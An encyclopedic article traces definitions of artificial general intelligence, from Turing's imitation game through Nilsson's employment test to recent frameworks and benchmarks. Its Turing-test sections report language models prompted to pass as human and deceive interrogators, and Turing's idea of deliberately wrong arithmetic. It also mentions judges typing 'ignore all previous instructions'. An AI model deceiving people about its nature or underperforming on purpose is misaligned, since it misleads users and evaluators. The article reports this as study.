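# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence, from Turing's Test to the 33-Author Definition of 2025

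## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at a broad range of tasks. An adult can follow an argument, plan a journey, learn the rules of a card game and write a letter of complaint, but most computer programs have been able to do at most one thing of this kind. Researchers and companies disagree on a more exact definition and have published rival ones for decades. Two careful people who apply different definitions to the same machine can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

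How AGI is defined has practical consequences. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and some contracts make rights depend on AGI's arrival. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever sets the working definition also determines when people can say AGI has arrived, which affects company valuations and regulation. The definition also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by people, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. The choice among them can move a forecast by decades. But definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with the same training who look at the same data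 still differ about dates.

### Breadth and level

A narrow AI is a system, such as a chess program, that is competent only in a limited class of tasks. It can still outperform people at those tasks. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any living person, but it can only do arithmetic. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists. The early chatbots that ran on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage) would attempt a much wider range of tasks, including essays, recipes, proofs and computer code, but they did many of them badly.

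*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, puts breadth and performance on separate axes of a table. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance ranges from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). The table classes AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI. It does not count calculator software as AI, although calculators are the clearest example of high skill without breadth. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still rated Emerging overall, because their mathematics and factual accuracy were weaker.

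A definition of AGI has to settle whether breadth alone is enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers, argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI, because generality is the key property and the models could attempt almost any topic. Morris and colleagues replied that a definition also needs a standard of performance. In their view, a model that attempts any arithmetic problem but cannot reliably solve it is not yet general in a useful sense.

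Breadth also comes in degrees. A program that plays every board game is broader than a chess program but much narrower than a person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the two columns in the 2023 table turn breadth into a yes-or-no matter. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead ranks systems on several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* explains that these levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

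### Definition, operationalization, benchmark

A verbal definition describes AGI in a sentence. For example, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term among computer scientists, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. An operationalization turns such a sentence into checkable tests and pass marks. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, and it tests a sample of the abilities that the operationalization covers.

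A driving licence has the same layers. The verbal definition is "fit to drive alone". The operationalization is the list of manoeuvres and the number of faults an examiner may overlook. The benchmark is the particular route through town on the day of the test, which a candidate can drive well while still being dangerous on a motorway.

Most of the difficulty lies in turning a one-sentence definition of AGI into tests. Morris and colleagues list three decisions this requires: which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They leave all three open, saying only that the required share will be very high and probably not 100 percent. In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (33 authors in all) do specify tasks for each ability, but they too stress that the result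 is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset".

Benchmarks also raise the problem of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an examiner who tests a system's memory for facts by asking about historical events. If the system can search the internet, the score reflects its searching. The score is also misleading if the system saw the questions during training, so the paper recommends keeping test items private and having a third party audit both the tasks and the results.

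Failing a test is usually more informative than passing it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI, among them understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Morris and colleagues observe that failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but a system that passed all five might still be unable to do other things. A tester can refute a claim of generality with one ordinary task that people can do and the machine cannot. To support the claim, testers need a large and varied sample of tasks, and they need to keep adding to it.

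### The four choices

Every definition of AGI depends on a choice of what to measure. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measured the reward an agent earns across many environments, and Nils Nilsson counted the ordinary human jobs that machines can do. François Chollet measured how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues used a profile of ten mental abilities. Aguilera Briones argues that proposals this different measure different quantities, so they cannot be treated as better and worse estimates of the same one.

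Aguilera Briones illustrates this with a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found the claim justified only under a definition that counts task performance, and not under definitions based on ability profiles, skill acquisition or levels. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is a worked illustration, and nobody has yet replicated it.

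A definition also has to settle an older question, whether to judge a machine by how it thinks or by how well. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reserves "human-like" for thinking by processes comparable to ours and uses "human-level" for comparable performance. Morris and colleagues count only performance, because researchers can observe what a machine does but have no agreed method for establishing whether it understands or is conscious.

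A definition that uses "human-level" must specify which people the system is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point. This is a good objection to definitions that leave the group unstated, but it is weaker against those that specify one, as most of the recent ones do. Burnell and colleagues call for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues compare the system on each skill with adults who have that skill, so only fluent, literate English speakers count when the task is English prose.

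Matching the median skilled adult across many fields is harder than it looks. A system that did so in law, carpentry estimates, Portuguese and organic chemistry would have a range that hardly any single person has. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule out such a composite. Their standard is what one well-educated person can often do, not the combined skills of all well-educated people.

Then comes the matter of whether strength in one area may offset weakness in another. Write s₁ to sₘ for a system's scores in m areas. An averaging rule sets one threshold T for the lot:

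(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m ≥ T

An every-area rule sets a threshold θᵢ for each area and requires all of them:

sᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every i from 1 to m

Under the averaging rule, excellent arithmetic can make up for a missing memory, but the every-area rule allows no such offset. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the every-area rule at two levels. A system must pass a threshold in each family of abilities, and its score in a family is its worst result on any of the test batteries there. A total score can hide serious gaps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on the 2025 definition despite a zero for storing long-term memories, although that definition requires 100% for AGI, at which point no gap remains to offset.

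The case for leniency toward uneven systems is that, as Morris and colleagues note, no individual performs consistently across all possible tasks, yet we still call people generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues, however, expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten mental faculties they list to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They therefore propose a profile instead of a total score. It shows the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. They concede that the link between a weak faculty and failure at practical work still needs empirical study.

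The remaining choice is the conditions of the test, which can greatly change the result. An important one is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, keeps and can use. In September 2026 the foundation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals a system must work out for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

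The conditions also include cost and time. The 2025 Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* cites Chollet's estimate that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on an earlier ARC-AGI test in an efficient mode, and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Whoever writes the definition must decide whether a model that costs $3,000 per puzzle still counts as able to do it.

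Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The same article describes a gradual narrowing. At first AGI covered any human task, including fixing a car, then the tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable ones among those. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI. A definition also has to settle how much supervision a system may need. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) contrasts a system that does well-specified tasks under close supervision with one that can be left alone, like an employee with the keys to the office, and people use the term AGI for both.

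### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system, here named Scribe, that writes and calculates as well as people who do those things for a living. On unfamiliar puzzles it matches an ordinary adult. It retains nothing from one session to the next and it has no body. Each score below is the percentage of a comparison group that Scribe outperforms, and all of them are invented. Against adults in general it gets 95 for writing, 99 for calculation, 50 for unfamiliar puzzles, 0 for recalling last week's session and 0 for handling objects. (Averaging percentiles is crude statistics, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.)

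The starting rule is lenient. It counts a system as AGI if the system averages at least 50 across the four non-physical areas, scored against adults in general and without outside aids. Every other row of the table changes one part of this rule.

| Choice changed | Rule | Scribe's result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average of at least 50 over four areas, against adults in general | (95 + 99 + 50 + 0) / 4 = 61 | Yes |
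| What is counted | Outperform at least 50% of adults at learning an unfamiliar trade over a month | 0, since each session's progress disappears | No |
| Comparison class | Same average, against experts in each area | (50 + 50 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 30 | No |
| Offsetting | At least 50 in every one of the four areas | 0 for memory | No |
| Conditions | Handling objects joins the average as a fifth area | (95 + 99 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 48.8 | No |

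Scribe fails only narrowly when physical tasks are included. Six more points on the puzzles would raise its average to 50, and it would count as AGI despite having neither a memory nor a body, which is a fair argument against averaging. If the rule counted only a five-minute typed conversation, both gaps could go unnoticed.

Changing the test conditions can also turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the pass mark stays at 50 in every area, but Scribe's harness now saves notes to a file and loads them at the start of the next session. If this raises the memory score to 60, Scribe passes in all four areas, although its makers have not changed the model. A critic will object that the memories are in the file and not in the model, and a defender will answer that people keep diaries. Burnell and colleagues' rule is to give the human participants the same tools as the machine. But people with notebooks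 also recall more of last week, and if Scribe outperforms only 35% of them, it fails again.

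## Turing's imitation game and later conversation tests, from 1950

The idea of judging a machine by typed conversation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. He opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. An answer would need definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question. Turing thought this absurd and proposed a game instead.

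### How the game works

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman by questioning them both. They type their answers to hide their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although saying that she is the woman helps little because the man can say the same.

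Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as before. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30% of games, the machine passes if they decide wrongly in at least 30% of its games. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) score the game this way in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, following the philosopher Jack Copeland.

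Turing was not consistent about who played the game. Later in the same paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and the judge has to pick the person. Temtsin and colleagues add that in 1952 Turing described a third version, in which a jury questions a single contestant, and that he wanted jurors who were not experts on machines.

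Typing hides the respondent's body, which suited Turing because he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. It also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. His imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and types 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

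### The forecast for about 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so 10⁹ means 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, so he expected an increase of roughly 6,000 times. He also thought that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

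*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of Turing's forecast and not his criterion, though later writers have often taken them for rules of the test. A machine that fools interrogators in 30% of five-minute games fulfils the forecast, but it still fails the test if men fool them in 45% of games.

### Definition, sufficient condition or substitute

The philosopher Ned Block reads Turing as a behaviourist, someone who thinks intelligence consists in behaving in certain ways, and so calls the test a definition of intelligence. Turing's text fits that reading poorly. He said he was replacing the question of whether machines can think "instead of attempting such a definition", and he thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

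Turing also allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone whose machine plays well. On his own account, then, a machine that fails the test may still be able to think. At most, the text supports treating success in the game as a sufficient condition for thinking, and Turing wanted people to ask about the game instead of asking whether machines can think. He does once write of "our criterion for 'thinking'", which gives Block's reading some support. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), remembered the paper as propaganda, written to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers could behave intelligently, a purpose that did not require an exact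 definition.

If passing the test is sufficient for general intelligence, then any machine that passes is AGI, no matter what else it cannot do. Most of the well-known objections dispute that passing is sufficient.

### Block, Searle and French

Block challenged the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine. A test lasts a fixed time and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations are possible. In Block's example, programmers write down in advance a sensible reply to everything the judge might type at every point in every possible conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as its programmers would, but it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them is the programmers'. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how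 it produces its answers.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the list. Even if the judge types only ten remarks, each chosen from 1,000 sensible ones, there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ conversations to prepare for. Any real machine that passes must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so the test can still serve as evidence of intelligence. The reply does not save the test as a definition, because a definition has to hold for imaginable machines as well as practical ones. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the imaginary machine lacks intelligence but disputes the reason. He faults its linguistic behaviour, because it says only what others told it in advance to say, like a suitor reciting lines that a friend whispers to him. A judge in another room cannot tell that the machine's lines were supplied this way.

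In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers convince Chinese speakers, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also manipulates symbols according to rules. His claim is broader than Block's because it covers every program, not only a giant list.

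The usual answer is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could become the whole system by memorizing the rulebook and working outdoors, and he still would not understand a word. His critics deny that this follows. Turing had already faced an older form of the objection from Professor Jefferson, who in 1949 demanded that a machine write sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already use oral examinations to tell whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and that anyone who rejects such evidence from machines will struggle to accept it from other people.

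Searle's argument matters little to a definition like that of Morris and colleagues, which counts only performance. Even if he is right that the Chinese room does not understand the language, it would still get the top score for its performance.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the imitation game tests for human intelligence and can miss other kinds. He compared it to a test devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes fail. French also thought that a judge could always expose a machine by asking questions nobody studies for, such as whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal. People's answers depend on associations picked up over a lifetime in a human body,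 so he expected that only a machine that had lived as people do could pass.

### Contests before the language models

Early programs could not hold a general conversation. ELIZA, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to whatever the user typed. In 1991 Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest for such programs. In its first format, as described by Temtsin and colleagues, each program conversed on one topic of its own and judges ranked the contestants by how human they seemed. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The organizers later promised $25,000 for convincing half the jury. They reserved the grand prize of $100,000 for a version of the test that also required a robot body, partly because some chatbots were doing better without showing any capacity for thought. The last contest took place in 2019.

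The best-known claim of a pass from this period came in 2014, when a third of the judges at an event run by the University of Reading took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. The organizers announced that it had passed, relying on Turing's 70% figure. Temtsin and colleagues object that this figure was Turing's forecast, not his scoring rule. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could easily excuse its gaps in English and general knowledge.

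### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first results of a much better experiment in 2025. The peer-reviewed account is Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was the person, how confident they were and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages each.

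The machines were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen used a basic prompt to tell all three models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. The prompt also included recent news and details of the experiment that a participant would know. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a fuller persona prompt, with instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study.

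The table gives each machine's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26 | 47 | 38 | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28 | 42 | 36 | 141 |
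| ELIZA | None | 18 | 27 | 23 | 133 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17 | 25 | 21 | 125 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Under this rule, judges who guess at random will pass any machine, but ELIZA's low score shows that these judges could catch a weak program. Random guessing would also not explain the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. Judges in both groups chose it over real people significantly more often than chance, and they were right in only 27% of its games, compared with the 70% in Turing's forecast. This result came about 25 years later than Turing forecast, and his storage estimate was too low for at least one of the two models that passed. LLaMa has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times what Turing thought necessary.

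Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match that idea better than a particular person does. The human witnesses had no instructions to play an introverted teenager, and might have done better with such instructions.

The weakest point of the result is its dependence on the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen reply, fairly, that every program needs instructions of some kind and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Still, neither model passed among the undergraduates with the basic prompt, even though it stated the task plainly. The models were much better at playing a persona they were given than at working out one for themselves.

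### Longer and stricter games

Five minutes gives judges little time to detect deception, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute Prolific games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little. The judges still could not identify the human more often than chance against either language model.

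*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a still longer test, in Finnish. The researchers expected the machine to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt, which partly answers the objection that the experimenter is doing the acting. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 too uncertain to count either way, so the machine passed under the researchers' preregistered rule.

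With 36 games, though, the result is imprecise. The published figures are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The reasons judges gave are better evidence. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were correct in only 2 because the machine had usually written the slang.

Temtsin and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They ran 37 games between a computer and a person with no time limit, excluded interrogators with expertise in AI, and also ran man-and-woman games as the benchmark Turing described. All but one interrogator identified the machine. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model prompted to use formal language in replies of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that succeeded in San Diego. Because the experiments differed in model, prompt and procedure, it is unclear which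 difference explains the results. The Finnish games suggest that unlimited time alone is not enough for interrogators to identify a newer model.

### Why a pass is not AGI

Jones and Bergen do not claim that the machines that passed are generally intelligent, and their results show why that claim would be a mistake. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, scored 23% and GPT-4o scored 21%, although GPT-4o could write computer code and summarize a legal document and ELIZA could do neither. A measure of general ability should not rate the two programs about equally. GPT-4o might have scored higher with the persona prompt, but a persona adds nothing to what a model knows or can work out, so a higher score would be further evidence that the test does not measure general ability.

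The interrogators were not looking for general ability. Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings and the like in half. Some of their most accurate verdicts were that a witness was human because he or she did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 intelligence was the biggest obstacle to seeming human. Their data support French's seagull argument. His other argument has held up less well, because questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked. This is probably because models can learn from the many things people have written about being in love or having the wind on their faces.

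Conversation tests also leave out much that a definition of AGI has to cover. GPT-5 won most of its 15-minute games despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage under the 2025 definition, because a short conversation with a stranger doesn't require remembering anything from previous days.

Harder versions would close some of these gaps. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or several hours, expert judges, payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. They don't list a game spread over several days, but this would make it hard for a machine to hide a lack of long-term memory. Specialist judges could expose shallow knowledge by questioning a witness closely on chemistry or contract law, though the human witness would need the same training, or the machine could be identified by its greater knowledge. Adversarial judges, who try to make the machine fail instead of chatting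 with it, also look promising. In the San Diego experiment, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried stock tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Some forecasting questions about AGI already include a long adversarial game as one of their conditions.

Other researchers have changed who takes part in the test. *Who are you?* has the machine imitate a particular person, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) includes several people and several AI systems in the same test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has language models judge 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games.

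A machine that passed days of questioning by experts would have shown far more ability than one that passed a five-minute chat. But a machine could also fail such a test for reasons unrelated to competence, by answering too quickly, knowing too much or admitting that it is a machine. A more direct way to find out whether a machine can do a bookkeeper's work is to have it do that work, and Nils Nilsson later based his employment test on this idea.

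## The term AGI and Nilsson's employment test, 1997 to 2012

The idea of judging a machine by the work it can do is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". The term's earliest known use is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* describes him as a graduate student at the University of Maryland. His main subject was the assembler, a proposed machine that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Gubrud feared that assemblers would lead to an arms race, and he thought advanced AI could do the same even if assemblers proved unworkable.

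He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as a system that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The system need not be conscious or resemble the brain in design.

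Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited arms production during the Cold War. Even highly motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and go home in the evening. AI that replaced them would remove this limit, and its owners could copy it without spending 20 years educating each copy. A fully automated arms industry could also build more automated factories, so a country that started late would keep falling further behind, which would make each rival want to start first.

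This argument depends only on a machine's ability to replace people. A machine much simpler than a brain would be just as dangerous if it could run an arms industry. Gubrud more or less concedes this, so his comparison with the brain seems unnecessary. Without it, his definition is close to Nilsson's employment test and to OpenAI's later definition, which refers to "economically valuable work".

### Goertzel, Legg and the 2007 book

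AI researchers arrived at the term independently of Gubrud. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities and needed a title. In a 2011 blog post, Goertzel recalled that his former colleague Shane Legg had suggested "artificial general intelligence", and that he himself had learned of Gubrud's paper only later. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. *Artificial intelligence*, Pablo and Leo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the book's editors with popularizing the term but not with coining it.

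Goertzel and Pennachin defined an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it. The definition doesn't compare the system with humans or set a pass mark, so researchers with very different ambitions could accept it. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay on "the direct path to AGI", concentrates on thinking at roughly the level of an animal, which would fall far short of AGI in Gubrud's sense. In 2008 Goertzel and others started a conference series on AGI, which first met in Memphis, Tennessee.

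The group was reacting against the way most AI researchers worked. Edward Feigenbaum (2003), a pioneer of programs that imitate expert judgment, defended the usual approach. He imagined a machine as good as Einstein at devising physical theories but very poor at ordinary language, which would be only partially intelligent by Turing's standard. He still thought that a science should divide its subject and study the parts more or less separately, and that researchers would have to settle for "partial intelligence" for a long time.

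Pei Wang argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that the field should build general-purpose systems that adapt to their surroundings and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. John McCarthy complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that many researchers had mistakenly redefined AI, sometimes by leaving people to do the parts of a task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

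IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, is a good example of what the dissenters objected to. To use its technology in a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) compares this to operating on a person's brain whenever they face a new sort of task.

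The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) rejects the suggestion that the field had lost its ambition. He says that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years, and that they had not achieved it because it is very hard. Brooks and the dissenters could both be right, since someone can hope for a general machine while spending a career on speech recognition. Researchers may also have had a social reason to choose modest projects. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted by Santilli, Nick Bostrom suggests that the field's history left many researchers reluctant to associate themselves with grand aims. Bostrom cites Nils Nilsson, who had complained about this attitude among his colleagues.

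### The employment test

Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had long hoped for a return to general systems. His 1995 article "Eye on the Prize" described the field's move from general-purpose programs to specialized ones and predicted a move back. His 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed the employment test as a way to measure the result.

The article appeared in the 25th anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*. In the same issue, Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, listed common complaints about the Turing test, among them that it depends too much on language and has too little contact with the physical world. Nilsson started from the range of things people do. A machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of them, including the jobs that employers pay people for, and conversation is only a part of most jobs. He therefore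 suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which a machine passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. The score is a fraction:

progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably / jobs that people ordinarily do

An employment test has several advantages. The machine doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, and partial success earns a partial score. Construct validity is less of a worry than usual, because having a machine do a proofreader's job is about the most direct way to measure whether it can. The test also measures what machines could do, so the score doesn't fall if a publisher keeps a human proofreader out of loyalty.

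Nilsson argued that researchers should build a general-purpose, educable system that could learn or be taught any of the thousands of human jobs, rather than work through the list one job at a time. Its makers would build in a limited but extensive set of abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and it would acquire the rest through education. In the slides of a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) connects this approach with Turing's suggestion of writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. If each job needed a separate program, work on even the thousandth would start nearly from scratch, whereas an educable system that had learnt bookkeeping would already have much of the knowledge a financial examiner needs.

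### Occupations, workers or tasks

Nilsson's wording allows more than one unit for the fraction. He wrote that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the *tasks* people perform for pay, but he measured progress by the share of *jobs*. A hypothetical economy has 1,000 workers in five occupations, and every job consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of the working day.

| Occupation | Workers | Tasks a machine can do, out of 10 |
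|---|---|---|
| Geographer | 10 | 10 |
| Proofreader | 20 | 10 |
| Financial examiner | 70 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 500 | 6 |
| Home health aide | 400 | 3 |

Machines can do the whole job in three occupations out of five:

3 / 5 = 60%

Those three occupations employ only 100 of the 1,000 workers:

(10 + 20 + 70) / 1,000 = 10%

If the unit is the task, and each occupation's tasks count in proportion to its workers, the share is:

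(100 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 52%

The same machines have automated most occupations and most of the working day, but they can fully replace only one worker in ten. Someone who wanted to announce human-level AI would count occupations, while a trade union might prefer to count workers. The drawback of counting tasks is that it gives credit for unfinished jobs. If a machine does nine-tenths of a home health aide's work but cannot lift the patient out of bed, the patient still needs an aide.

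Economists have run into the same difficulty with real data. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, rated 702 occupations and put 47% of American employment at high risk from computers. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at what individual workers do within their occupations and put the figure at 9%. Both figures estimate what computers might eventually do, so neither is a score on Nilsson's test. But they suggest that the choice between rating whole occupations and looking at individual workers' tasks can affect the result more than a decade of technical progress.

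### Jobs that change, jobs that need a body

Jobs also change when machines take over parts of them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in work for the OECD that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. One of the jobs in Nilsson's slides is dishwasher. Washing plates was once most of that job, and a machine now does it by spraying hot water inside a closed cabinet, without hands. The person who used to wash the plates now scrapes and stacks them, and the machine does almost none of that work.

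If testers update the list of jobs every year, machines can take over one task after another while the score barely moves, because each job is redefined as the tasks people still do. With a frozen list, the score will rise and is easier to compare from year to year, but the list will gradually become outdated as jobs like switchboard operator disappear. Nilsson's emphasis on education partly addresses this problem, since a system that can learn any job could also learn one that did not exist when its makers built it.

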